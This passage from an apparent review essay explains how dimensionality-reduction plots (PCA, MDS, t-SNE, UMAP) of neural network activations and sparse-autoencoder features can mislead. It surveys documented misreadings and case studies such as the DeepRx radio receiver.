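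To explain the horseshoes, they analysed a model in which members are spaced evenly along a line from left to right. MDS can recover this line from the exact distances but not from the levelled-off ones. Suppose there are 11 members, with adjacent members 0.1 apart and the two at the ends 1 apart. After the transformation, adjacent members are 0.095 apart and the ends are 0.63 apart. Ten steps of 0.095 along a straight line would put the ends 0.95 apart, so the line has to bend to bring them closer together.

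The bend therefore comes from the distance measure and doesn't show that members differ in a second way. A reader unaware of this might look for a political meaning in the vertical axis, or conclude that the two ends of a party have something in common. The order of members along the curve is informative, since in the model it matches their order from left to right.

Even completely random data can produce such an arch. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, examined a common way to visualise training, which is to record all of a network's parameters at successive steps and plot them with PCA. Such plots usually show a smooth curve, and the first two components hold most of the variance. Since random data can produce a similar curve, the curve alone is not evidence that training follows a simple path through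 a nearly flat part of the parameter space.

For comparison, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein worked out what PCA does to a random walk, in which every step goes in a random direction. They proved that for a long walk in a space with far more dimensions than steps, component k holds a share of the variance equal to

6 / (π²k²)

This gives 61% of the variance for the first component and 15% for the second, although the walk has no preferred direction. After t of n steps, the walk's position along component k is proportional to cos(πkt/n). Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola. Walks of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions matched the predicted curves closely.

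The cause is similar to that of the horseshoes. The squared distance between two points on the walk grows in proportion to the number of steps between them, so after 100 steps the walk is only about 10 times as far from its start as after one. Because distance grows more slowly as the steps add up, PCA bends the sequence into an arch. This holds for almost any distribution of random steps, as long as the steps average to zero and vary in many more directions than there are steps.

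Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein then looked at real training runs of a linear image classifier and of ResNet-50, a large image network. The variance was spread over the components similarly to that of a random walk with drift, which also moves steadily in a fixed direction. In a long walk with drift, the first component captures the drift, and the others behave as they would without it. Training isn't just a random walk, because it lowers the loss. But random steps would also produce a smooth curve and a high share of variance in two components, so these features are weak evidence that training followed a simple path.

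## Properties of neural activations that make their plots harder to read

Most of the measurements so far come from cells, digits and encoded paragraphs. Plots of activations and SAE features have the same problems, plus others that come from how networks store information and how researchers collect the vectors.

### Concepts as directions

Much interpretability work assumes the linear representation hypothesis. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes an activation under this hypothesis as a sum of directions that each encode one concept, so a linear map can read out how strongly a concept is present. The best-known example comes from word vectors, where king − man + woman lands close to queen, so the step from man to woman has nearly the same direction and length as the step from king to queen.

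Neither t-SNE nor UMAP preserves straight lines, angles or parallel steps. Three points spaced one unit apart on a straight line have squared distances of 1, 1 and 4. Adding 100 to each squared distance gives 101, 101 and 104, and the angle at the middle point falls from 180° to 61°. The points then form a nearly equilateral triangle, but t-SNE gives them the same affinities as before. So if the steps from man to woman and from king to queen point in different directions in a plot, that is no evidence against a shared gender direction, and parallel steps would be little evidence for one.

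PCA is a linear projection, so it can change angles but draws parallel steps as parallel. For this reason, *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) uses PCA rather than UMAP to study the shapes that token positions form.

A concept direction can also have almost no effect on which points are neighbours. Suppose a network's activations for six statements, one true and one false on each of three topics, have two coordinates. The first is 0, 1 or 3, depending on the topic. The second is 0.1 for true statements and −0.1 for false ones, so a linear classifier that uses its sign is always right. But the second coordinate accounts for only 0.6% of the variance, and every statement's nearest neighbour is the statement on the same topic with the opposite truth value, 0.2 away. From the true statement on the first topic, the true and false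 statements are 1.00 and 1.02 away on the second topic, and 3.00 and 3.01 away on the third.

A neighbour plot would show three tight pairs, each with one true and one false statement. If the dots were coloured by truth value, the colours would look mixed. The next layer could still multiply the second coordinate by 50 and base its output on it, but a reader who saw only the plot might conclude that the network doesn't represent truth.

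In trained networks, too, one feature can explain much more of the variance than another that the network has learned equally well. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) describes a small network trained on 32 binary inputs to report the value of one input (the easy feature) and whether the sum of four others was odd (the hard feature). The network did both perfectly on new inputs. In the layer before the output, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%, according to the summary in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025). A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters that differed only in the easy feature.

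To check that both directions mattered, Lampinen and colleagues moved the activations along each one. Moving them along the hard feature's direction flipped the network's answer for that feature without changing its answer for the easy one, unless the step was extremely large. Flipping the hard feature's answer also took a much smaller step than flipping the easy feature's, even though the hard feature's direction was invisible in the plot.

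This result is about PCA, and t-SNE might do better. If each feature divides the inputs evenly, two inputs that have the same value for the easy feature are about 10% farther apart when their values for the hard one differ. t-SNE can amplify this difference if the other distances are nearly equal.

Features also tended to take up a larger share of the variance if the network learned them earlier or if they appeared more often in the training data. But some image networks represented shape more strongly than colour, even though shape was harder to learn, so a reader can't assume that the most prominent clusters reflect the simplest features.

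### Near-orthogonal feature directions

Many plots show SAE directions instead of activations. There are too many of these directions for all of them to be at right angles to each other, but most pairs nearly are. When the directions are scaled to length 1, most pairs are therefore about √2 apart, and a two-dimensional plot can't place that many points at roughly equal distances from each other.

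Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained sparse autoencoders on Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. Each of the model's 18 layers yielded 4,608 directions in a 1,152-dimensional space. UMAP plots of these directions, made with cosine distance, all showed structureless clouds. The mean cosine similarity between pairs of directions was 0.0007.

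The mean absolute cosine is better evidence that the directions are nearly orthogonal than that mean, in which positive and negative cosines cancel out. It was between 0.033 and 0.040, depending on the layer. A cosine of 0.04 or −0.04 changes the distance between two directions by about 2%, from 1.414 to 1.386 or 1.442. For comparison, *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) gives the standard deviation of the cosine between random directions in d dimensions as 1/√d. With 1,152 dimensions, the standard deviation is 0.029, which corresponds to a mean absolute cosine of about 0.024. Geneformer's features are thus only slightly less orthogonal than random directions.

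But the features were far from unrelated. Kendiukhov also measured which ones were active together, across four million token positions, using

PMI(i, j) = log₂ [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

This is positive if features i and j are active together more often than chance would predict. A community-detection algorithm then sorted the features into 6 to 12 modules per layer, 141 modules in all, with themes such as the cell cycle, immune signalling and metabolism. The directions hardly reflected these modules. The average cosine was only 0.075 standard deviations higher within modules than between them. If the cosines follow a bell curve, a pair from the same module would be more similar than a pair from different modules only about 52% of the time.

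Kendiukhov warns that when so few modules cover nearly all the features, sharing a module may be almost unavoidable, and that features may be active together for statistical rather than biological reasons. The modules are good evidence that co-activation contains structure missing from the directions, but weaker evidence that each module is a biological unit.

In Geneformer, the squared distance between a typical pair of SAE feature directions differs from 2 by about 4%. Changes of 1% were enough to give Bergam and colleagues completely different plots of equidistant points, so plots of these directions may be close to the point where tiny differences determine the layout. This is inferred from two separate results, not measured by comparing plots of SAE features.

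The averages also hide the closest pairs, which matter most in a neighbour plot. A set of directions can be nearly equidistant overall and still include small groups worth finding. Among 4,608 random directions in 1,152 dimensions, a direction's nearest neighbour would typically have a cosine of about 0.11, so a feature whose nearest neighbour has a cosine of 0.6 is much closer to it than chance would explain. In Gemma 2, Yan and colleagues found that features about Fox News had a feature about wolves as their nearest neighbour across layers, and the UMAP plots by Bricken and colleagues contained recognisable clusters.

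Whether groups appear also depends on how similarity is measured. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) studied a layer of the image classifier InceptionV1 with many curve and line detectors. Two curve detectors for different orientations are the same kind of feature but can have quite different directions. In a UMAP plot of ordinary SAE directions, the curve detectors showed some internal order, but the boundaries between families of features were unclear.

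Gorton then trained an autoencoder to predict the layer's responses to 32 rotated and reflected versions of each image. To compare two features, she applied each of the 32 transformations to one of them and kept the highest cosine similarity. In the new UMAP plot, the features separated into families, including one for divots and corners. She had changed both the autoencoder and the similarity measure, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a missing cluster as evidence that features are unrelated.

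### Very large coordinates

Sometimes a few coordinates determine most of the distance between activations. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports activation values of around 8,000 in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with largest values of 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1124-7B. Suppose one coordinate is about 8,000 and differs by 1% between two tokens, while 1,500 other coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1. The first coordinate differs by 80 and the distance across all the others is about 55, so a token's nearest neighbours would depend mainly on the first coordinate.

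In models with very large activations, one or two principal components explained 50 to 90% of the variance in the affected layers, whereas Llama-3-8B and OLMo needed hundreds of components to explain as much. A PCA plot of an affected layer may therefore show little more than the size of one or two coordinates, even if it captures 90% of the variance.

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to three "rogue dimensions" often dominated both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity in models such as BERT and GPT-2, even though other dimensions mattered more to the models' behaviour. Standardising the data, by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, corrected the problem.

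Extreme coordinates may still have a function. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (2025) traces those in the last layer to a heuristic of predicting common words. If so, standardising also makes something the model uses count for less in the plot, though the researcher may want this.

These outlier dimensions are extreme for most inputs, whereas massive activations occur only for particular tokens, often the first one in a text. Ning and colleagues found that the first token's activation vector was far longer than the others in the middle layers of GPT-2 and LLaMA. In LLaMA, this happened with nearly any token placed first. The researchers left the first token out of many of their plots because a few very long vectors can obscure the structure among the rest. They say this applies to UMAP with Euclidean distance as well as to PCA, but the effect on UMAP should be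 milder, since UMAP uses only distances between neighbours and a remote point is rarely a neighbour of ordinary tokens.

Cosine distance removes the effect of a vector's length but not the effect of a dominant coordinate. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) compared directions for negation in several languages and found that one huge coordinate greatly inflated the cosine similarities in two Gemma 3 models. It corrected for this by setting that coordinate to zero before comparing directions.

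Cosine distance also doesn't prevent all outliers. Ning and colleagues used it to make six UMAP plots of LLaMA activations, and in three of them outliers squeezed the other points into a smaller area, once severely. Differences in the vectors' lengths can't have caused this, because cosine distance ignores length. All six plots still showed the result they cared about, a separation between the outputs of attention layers and those of the feed-forward layers that follow them.

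### A shared mean direction

Activations usually lie to one side of the origin, so they all share a large component. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measured this in GPT-2 by averaging the activations for each vocabulary item. The length of the overall mean grew from 35 to 379 across the layers. An item's typical distance from that mean was about 0.8 times the mean's length in early and middle layers, and 0.3 times in the last. Two items whose deviations from the mean are at right angles to it and to each other would have a cosine similarity of about 0.6 in the middle layers and 0.9 in the last, even though their deviations share no component.

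The effect is just as large in other models. In the middle layers of UniAR, which handles both text and images, *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* reports an average cosine of 0.75 between random text activations, and 0.65 between a random text activation and a random image activation. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an extreme case in Mamba, a language model that carries a running state from token to token. Its final states for ten unrelated sentences had an average cosine of 0.9999. Averaging the model's outputs over all tokens instead lowered this to 0.453.

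A high average cosine doesn't necessarily spoil a plot, because t-SNE and UMAP rescale distances around each point, but it matters when it changes which points are neighbours. Suppose the mean is (10, 0) and three activations deviate from it by (0, 1), (0, 3) and (0, −0.5). The first makes an angle of 11° with the second and 9° with the third, so the third is closer to it by cosine distance. After centring, which subtracts the mean from every vector, the first and second point in the same direction and the third points the opposite way, so the second is closer to the first.

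Centring moves every point by the same amount, so it doesn't change Euclidean distances. Centring the data before running UMAP with Euclidean distance therefore has no effect.

| Step | Effect with Euclidean distance | Effect with cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the mean vector | None | Removes the shared direction and can change the neighbours |
| Scale every vector to length 1 | Gives the same neighbours as cosine distance | None |
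| Standardise each coordinate | Keeps large coordinates from dominating | Does the same and also removes the shared direction |
| Set the largest coordinates to zero | Removes their influence and any information they carry | Does the same |

Centring can also make a comparison worse. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) tests how well a language model's activations for 169 demographic groups agree with survey data. Centring raised the correlation across all groups from 0.185 to 0.301 by aligning the scales of different types of group. But the comparison that mattered was within each of the three types tested, and there the correlation fell, in one case from 0.455 to 0.375.

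### Tokens from the same text or position

Two tokens may be neighbours because of where the researcher found them. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split each activation into four parts:

activation = overall mean + position effect + text effect + remainder

The position effect is the average activation at one position across all passages, minus the overall mean. The text effect is the average activation across all positions in one passage, minus the same mean. For GPT-2 on web text, the text effects of two passages from the same document had an average cosine similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.10 for passages from different documents. For Llama 2, the figures were 0.43 and 0.17.

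Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents deception, and collects 100 tokens from each of 100 texts, half of them honest and half deceptive. Every token has 99 others from its own text, more than the 90 neighbours that t-SNE uses at a perplexity of 30, so the plot might consist of 100 islands, one for each text. Each island would have a single colour because all the tokens in a text share its label. Honesty and deception would then look perfectly separated even if the model had encoded only each text's subject and style.

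Taking one token from each text avoids this. The activation atlas by Carter and colleagues similarly used one patch per image. Subtracting the text effect doesn't help in the deception example, because it removes everything that is constant within a text, including the label.

A token's position in the text can produce patterns too. Song and Zhong put the size of the position effect relative to the centred activations, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.84 for GPT-2 and 0.14 for Llama 2. Ning and colleagues plotted the average activation at each position and found a helix in GPT-2 and, in LLaMA, a long tail of early positions leading into a dense cloud. They couldn't tell whether the tail came from the way LLaMA encodes position or from activations becoming more alike as the preceding text gets longer. If one group in a plot contains mostly early tokens and another mostly late ones, the gap between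 them may be due to position rather than meaning.

How much this matters depends on the model and the texts. For Llama 2 on Wikipedia articles, the text effects had a cosine of 0.60 within documents and 0.47 between them, a much smaller gap than on web text. To check their own plots, researchers can colour the dots by text and by position before colouring them by concept.

### Curved concepts and split features

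Some concepts vary continuously and don't lie along a single direction. Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences that differed mainly in one property, such as age, temperature, colour or day of the week. PCA plots of the activations at layer 19 showed smooth curves and surfaces, which they call manifolds, with the days arranged in a cycle. Moving an activation along such a curve changed the model's output smoothly, so the output seems to depend on the shape.

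An SAE could represent a manifold with a few directions that together span the space it lies in, or it could divide the manifold into pieces and assign a separate feature to each. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on the same layer and found something in between, which they call dilution. Many partly redundant features each covered a stretch of the manifold, and reconstructing it took far more features than it had dimensions. When the manifold represented calendar years, most of the SAEs learned some features for the last digit, each active on every tenth year, and others for the decade.

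They then tested which measures of similarity could recover the groups, using the three most important features for each of three concepts: colours, days and temperature. The cosine between feature directions failed to do so. The two measures that worked best were based on activity. One was the probability that one feature is active given that another is, and the other came from an Ising model, which estimates how strongly two features are linked after accounting for the activity of all the others. The test covered only nine features, but there is a geometric reason to expect the result, since features for neighbouring stretches of a curve need not point in similar directions.

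A UMAP plot of SAE directions would therefore probably not show the days as a cycle or the years as a line. The year features have no natural order, since a feature for one final digit applies to every decade. The plot might scatter the features for one concept, or show them as several small groups that look like unrelated concepts. These predictions are inferences from the similarity test, but they suggest that gaps between features in a plot are poor evidence that the model divides a concept into separate categories.

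Plotting features by how often they are active together may not solve the problem. If each feature covers its own stretch of a curve, two features for the same concept are rarely active together, so the plot would place them far apart. The Ising model can handle this case because a strong negative link also counts as evidence that two features belong together. Bhalla and colleagues still describe this grouping as a workaround, because features that respond to several things at once make the links less clear.

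## Documented misreadings

Wattenberg and colleagues warned about misreading t-SNE plots in 2016, and Coenen and Pearce published a similar guide to UMAP in 2019. Researchers still use both kinds of plot to answer questions that the methods weren't designed for. Surveys show roughly how often they do this, but not how often it leads them to a false conclusion. Few people have checked plots of neural networks for these problems.

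### How often the method doesn't fit the question

In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed papers in visual analytics, the field that builds interactive tools for exploring data. They searched the main visualization journals and conferences for papers published since 2008, the year t-SNE appeared, and kept 136 of the 312 they found. Of these, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP, which came out only in 2018.

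Two coders sorted what the papers did with their plots into seven tasks. They then used earlier benchmarks and user studies to decide which methods suit each task.

| Task | What the reader does | Methods that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood identification | Looks for the points most similar to a given point | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Outlier identification | Looks for outliers, or decides whether a point belongs to a cluster | t-SNE, UMAP |
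| Cluster identification | Counts or selects clusters | t-SNE, UMAP |
| Point distance investigation | Takes the distance between two points as a measure of how different they are | PCA, MDS |
| Class separability investigation | Judges how distinct the labelled classes are | PCA, MDS |
| Cluster distance investigation | Takes the distance between clusters as a measure of how different they are | PCA, MDS |
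| Cluster density investigation | Takes the density of a cluster as a measure of how varied its points are | PCA, MDS |

Class separability matters most for neural networks, because researchers often use these plots to show how a trained model tells classes apart. Jeon and colleagues accept that t-SNE and UMAP can show how mixed the classes are, but they cite several studies in which these methods exaggerated the distance between classes.

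Jeon and colleagues call it misuse when a paper uses a method for a task it doesn't suit. Most papers chose suitable methods for the three identification tasks, but far fewer did for the other four. t-SNE had the most misuses, and UMAP had the highest rate of misuse. About half of the papers that used PCA or MDS also misused them, so UMAP's rate must be about half or higher. The pattern was similar when the researchers left out papers older than the two guides, which suggests the guides have had little effect.

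Of the 136 papers, 44% also gave no reason for their choice of method. Others gave poor reasons, such as calling t-SNE a default option or citing the original UMAP paper as evidence that UMAP preserves global structure. One paper argued that t-SNE is stable because its optimisation is non-convex, but non-convexity is a reason to expect different results from different starting positions.

### Misuse is not the same as error

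Jeon and colleagues classified papers by method and task, and didn't check whether the papers' conclusions were true. A paper that uses UMAP to argue that two clusters are far apart counts as a misuse even if they are far apart. The same paper would count as correct if it used PCA, but it wouldn't necessarily be more accurate. PCA can also reproduce distances poorly, as it did for the Wikipedia paragraphs.

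The definition also makes some misuse almost unavoidable. Users of a tool with a single plot may look for clusters and then compare the distances between them. None of the four methods suits both tasks, because t-SNE and UMAP suit finding clusters while PCA and MDS suit comparing distances. This may be one reason the misuse rate is so high even for PCA and MDS.

The classification also doesn't account for settings, because almost none of the papers reported them. Whether a reading is justified can depend on the settings, as Wattenberg and colleagues showed in a test with three clusters.

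The coding required some judgement, since the coders inferred a paper's task from its examples when the paper didn't state it. Before they discussed their differences, their agreement was 0.62 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The distinction between partial and full misuse also changed between versions of the study. In a preprint with the same title, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) called a misuse full if the method suited none of a paper's tasks. In the published version, the distinction depends on whether all or only some of a paper's methods serve unsuitable tasks. The overall contrast between the two groups of tasks is therefore more reliable than the split between partial and full misuse.

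In user studies, people made more mistakes when the method didn't suit the task. Xia and colleagues (2021) asked people to do cluster-analysis tasks on plots made with different methods. According to Jeon and colleagues' summary, participants were best at identifying clusters and outliers with t-SNE and UMAP, but compared distances between clusters more accurately with PCA. A second user study, by Ventocilla and Riveiro, reached a similar conclusion. These studies don't show how many of the 136 papers contain such mistakes.

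### What scientists in other fields read from plots

Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, studied fields outside computer science. They found 21,249 papers from 2013 to 2023 that cited at least one of 78 dimensionality reduction methods. The three most cited were t-SNE, PCA and UMAP. They then closely read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business and recorded each paper's interpretation of its plots.

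| What the paper interpreted | Share of 71 papers |
|---|---|
| Several clusters, compared with one another | 65% |
| Regions, axes or directions of the whole plot | 48% |
| The plot's relationship to another variable, such as one shown by colour | 41% |
| A single cluster | 32% |
| A single point | 13% |
| Several individual points | 11% |
| Outliers | 7% |

Few papers discussed individual points or their neighbours, which t-SNE and UMAP are designed to show. Most compared clusters, and nearly half interpreted regions or axes, but these plots don't reliably support either kind of reading.

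One of the papers plotted biofuels burned at different temperatures and concluded that the type of fuel separated the clusters more than the temperature did. That conclusion is reasonable for a PCA plot if the first two components hold most of the variance, but for a UMAP plot it would need a separate calculation.

The percentages don't separate these two situations, so they aren't error rates. PCA was much more common than t-SNE and UMAP in these fields, and its axes do have a meaning. Cashman and colleagues still conclude that misinterpretation is common, particularly when people interpret the plot by eye.

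The sample was also small, with only 14 papers from physics. It included only papers that had more than five citations and whose text was easy to obtain, so rarely cited papers may differ.

Neither review looked specifically at interpretability research. Jeon and colleagues suggest that misuse may be even more common outside visual analytics, where people presumably know less about these methods. That is plausible, but they have no data on it. The two reviews are not fully independent, because Hyeon Jeon worked on both. He also helped develop UMATO, one of the alternatives that the 2026 paper recommends for preserving distances.

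### How a misleading plot gets chosen

Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who regularly use these methods, including researchers in computer vision and natural language processing. Four of them knew of no methods other than t-SNE, UMAP and PCA, and two of those four could hardly tell the three apart. Five had followed recommendations from fellow researchers. One said, "My advisor recommended UMAP, and I used it without verification". Two had asked ChatGPT, which suggested the same three methods.

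Three participants used UMAP regardless of what they wanted to learn from the plot, because they thought reviewers might object to a less familiar method.

Most worryingly, eight of the 12 had adjusted the settings of t-SNE or UMAP by hand until the plot was easy to interpret or looked good, with well-separated classes or clusters. Four had done so without understanding what the settings did.

This kind of tuning can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose a researcher makes ten plots of the same activations and publishes the one that shows honest and deceptive statements farthest apart. The separation partly reflects that choice, and a reader who sees only one plot cannot correct for it. The effect would occur with any method, but it is greater with t-SNE and UMAP because their plots can change so much between settings.

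People may also prefer separated clusters for reasons unrelated to the data. According to Jeon and colleagues, a study by Doh and colleagues (2025) found that a perceptual factor leads practitioners to prefer plots with clearly separated classes or clusters. If so, researchers may pick such plots without meaning to mislead anyone, and readers may find them more convincing. Jeon worked on that study too, but earlier work by Morariu and colleagues also found that clear separation strongly influences which plots people prefer.

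In a second set of interviews, Jeon and colleagues asked eight specialists in dimension reduction why the warnings hadn't worked. Five blamed the excellent software for t-SNE and UMAP, since people who want to try another method often struggle to find a version that runs. Others said that even survey papers are hard for beginners to follow. One was certain that misuse was producing false findings somewhere at that moment. That may well be true, but it is a general expectation, not an example. All eight considered misuse a continuing problem, which is unsurprising because the researchers had recruited them from people who had written about it.

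### A suspected tear in a radio receiver

Possible misreadings of network activation plots can be separated into three kinds. Someone may have compared the plot with the full space and found the plot wrong. A researcher may have drawn a conclusion that the method can't support, whether or not it is true. Or someone may suspect an error but not have established it.

One suspected error involves DeepRx, a radio receiver built as a convolutional network that takes a radio signal and estimates which bits the transmitter sent. *Refining Neural Activation Patterns for Layer-Level Concept Discovery in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (Tuononen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the network's layers sort signals into distinct types. The signals were simulated, so the researchers knew the conditions behind each one, including the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the speed of the user's device,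 and the delay spread, which measures how far apart in time the echoes of a signal arrive.

A layer of DeepRx has several channels, each of which outputs a grid of numbers for every signal. Tuononen and colleagues standardised each channel, estimated how its values were distributed, and described that distribution with ten numbers. They then clustered the signals with HDBSCAN, which groups points in dense regions and leaves other points unclustered. They set the minimum cluster size to five signals.

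They tried this with and without UMAP on OUT-POST, a layer in the network's final block. Without UMAP, HDBSCAN put about 19,000 of the 40,000 signals into 139 clusters, which were fairly easy to interpret. Some clusters were at the low end of the SNR range and others at the high end. When UMAP first reduced the data to five dimensions, HDBSCAN put about 24,000 signals into 1,176 clusters with no clear physical meaning. The average cluster shrank from about 137 signals to 20.

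Tuononen and colleagues suspect that UMAP tore continuous data into pieces. They point to Coenen and Pearce's examples of such tears and to Damrich and Hamprecht's analysis of UMAP's loss. But they didn't test whether signals on opposite sides of a gap had been neighbours before UMAP was applied.

UMAP may instead have turned small random clumps into groups dense enough for HDBSCAN to count as clusters, because it leaves out differences in density and pulls neighbours tightly together. McInnes and colleagues saw UMAP produce this kind of structure from random points in a cube. A tear would place some former neighbours far apart, whereas this effect would leave only small gaps between them.

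Whatever the cause, the clusters were unstable. The table shows how the clustering of an earlier layer, B1-PRE, changed with the minimum cluster size. In the columns with UMAP, it again reduced the data to five dimensions.

| Minimum cluster size | Clusters with UMAP | Unclustered signals with UMAP | Clusters without UMAP | Unclustered signals without UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 579 | 21,620 | 10 | 22,137 |
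| 9 | 2 | 15 | 6 | 24,623 |
| 11 | 236 | 19,279 | 2 | 18,543 |

With UMAP, HDBSCAN put nearly every signal into two clusters at a minimum cluster size of 9, but at 7 or 11 it found hundreds of clusters and left out about half the signals. HDBSCAN is partly responsible, because it has to select either a few large clusters or many small ones. Its results also changed somewhat without UMAP, but less than with it.

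The number of UMAP dimensions could matter just as much. Tuononen and colleagues clustered B1-PRE activations without standardising or summarising the channels, using a minimum cluster size of three. They found 2,207 clusters with 5 dimensions, 1,735 with 10 and 2 with 15.

The researchers avoided this misreading by using UMAP only to draw plots, not to prepare data for clustering. The problem isn't limited to two-dimensional plots. People often use UMAP to reduce activations to five or ten dimensions because clustering algorithms struggle in thousands of dimensions, and the resulting clusters may reflect UMAP as much as the activations.

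### Conclusions that go beyond the method

*ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) presents a tool for examining how well the layers of an image model separate classes. The tool summarises each channel's activation for a small set of images and plots each image as a dot. In the paper's main example, the dots for different shark classes overlap, while the dogs form several clusters. The paper takes the overlap as a sign that the model confuses the shark classes with one another, and the several dog clusters as a sign of confusion within the dog class.

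The conclusion about sharks has some independent support. The tool also calculates the Jaccard similarity between images, based on how much their activations overlap, and this was high for the shark classes. Users can check the scatterplot against this number because it doesn't depend on the positions of the dots. Similar activations don't prove that the model makes mistakes, though, because a linear classifier may still separate the classes.

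The conclusion about dogs goes further than a plot can support. A class that forms several clusters may contain several kinds of image, such as faces and whole bodies. The next layer can still classify them all as dogs if some combination of channels distinguishes them from everything else. Showing that the variation among dogs causes confusion would require evidence that the model classifies some of these images wrongly or with low confidence. The example also has very few images, and a handful of dots can easily split into groups by chance.

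The choice of method matters more when a user compares distances between classes. In de Bodt and colleagues' benchmark, PCA and MDS had higher distance correlations than t-SNE and UMAP on all four datasets. This is strong evidence against treating t-SNE or UMAP as generally better at showing how far apart classes are. A t-SNE or UMAP plot might still be more useful for spotting mislabelled images, another purpose of ChannelExplorer, because a cat among the dogs stands out however far apart the two classes are.

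People can draw the same kind of conclusion from plots of SAE features. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, for example, remarks on how far apart groups of features lie. No one has shown that these remarks are wrong, but only a comparison of whole groups in the full space could support them.

The distances behind such a plot may also differ very little. Suppose all feature directions have length 1, and the features in one group have a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the immunology feature, while those in another have a similarity of 0. The two groups are then 1.34 and 1.41 away from it, a difference of about 5%, but a UMAP plot could draw the second group several times as far away as the first. Most directions in a large SAE are nearly at right angles to one another, so a group drawn far from a feature is often just unrelated to it, and a group drawn even farther away is hardly more so.

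Claims that a group of features is tight or dispersed have the same weakness, because UMAP removes most differences in density. The average cosine similarity within each group would be much better evidence.

### Plots that someone has shown to be wrong

Direct comparisons have shown a plot of a network's representations to be wrong in only a few cases. One involves a pair of music-album features that Yan and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B. This is clear evidence of an error, since UMAP is supposed to keep nearest neighbours together. However, it is only one pair, and every UMAP plot of thousands of features will misplace many.

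Bergam and colleagues produced a larger error when they deliberately blurred the news topics in a t-SNE plot of RoBERTa vectors, so their test doesn't show how often such errors happen by accident.

In other cases, the plot was accurate but an obvious conclusion from it would have been wrong. Rauber and colleagues' plot of an untrained network showed groups of digits, which a reader could have mistaken for evidence of learning.

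Lampinen and colleagues' PCA plot could have misled people in the opposite direction, because it showed no sign of a feature the network had learned perfectly. Similarly, Kendiukhov's UMAP plots showed no structure, which fairly represented the feature directions but not which features were active together.

In all these examples, the people who made the plot also found the problem. None is a published claim about a model that someone else later overturned. The lack of such cases here doesn't mean that published claims are usually right. To expose an error, someone has to obtain the activations, repeat the analysis and compare the result with the full space, and there is little reason to do this for a plot used as an illustration. Researchers who check their own plots before publication will also tend to drop the conclusions that fail, so those errors never become public.

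The lack of overturned claims is therefore weak evidence in either direction. Jeon and colleagues' count shows that many researchers risk misreading these plots, and the benchmarks show that the risk is real, but nobody has measured how often it leads to a false belief about a network.

### A plot that later tests supported

The radio receiver is also a case where independent tests supported what the plots appeared to show. Besides clustering the signals, Tuononen and colleagues used UMAP to plot DeepRx's activations in two dimensions. In layer B1-PRE, the signals formed one continuous band, ordered from low to high SNR, rather than separate groups.

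HDBSCAN, applied without UMAP, also found no clear groups. With a simpler summary of each channel, it put 38,373 of the 40,000 signals into one cluster. That cluster's average SNR of 7.50 decibels and standard deviation of 10.10 match those of the whole dataset, in which SNR was spread evenly from −10 to 25 decibels, so the cluster wasn't limited to one part of the range. The researchers had chosen settings that left few signals unclustered, which favours large clusters, but a separate score for cluster quality was also close to zero.

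The band makes sense physically, because conventional receivers also adjust gradually as noise increases. Tuononen and colleagues make a slightly stronger claim, that SNR clearly dominates the activation space. The plot shows that signals with similar SNR tend to be neighbours, but measuring how much of the variation in the activations is due to SNR would require a calculation in the full space.

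The evidence about delay spread is more direct. Plots of the raw activations from two layers, B3-POST and OUT-POST, showed no clear pattern when the researchers coloured the signals by delay spread. A missing pattern in a plot is weak evidence, but they also trained separate models to predict delay spread from each layer's activations. All of these models did poorly on signals outside the training data and mostly predicted values near the average.

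A failed predictor doesn't prove that the information is absent. These models overfitted, meaning they kept improving on their training data but not on new signals, and a better model might have succeeded. But the plots also suggest that the information is absent, and there is a physical reason to expect the predictors to fail. At the simulated bandwidth, the receiver can't distinguish echoes that arrive less than about 174 nanoseconds apart, and the delay spreads ranged from only 10 to 300 nanoseconds.

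In another experiment, Tuononen and colleagues tested whether signals with a delay spread of 1,000 nanoseconds, far outside the usual range, would fall into the clusters they had found in B1-PRE. With their improved summary of the channels, only two of these signals did, compared with 79.0% of the test signals from the usual range. The activations must therefore change when the delay spread is very large. The plots and predictors support the claim that DeepRx carries little usable information about delay spread between 10 and 300 nanoseconds, but not the claim that it ignores delay spread altogether.

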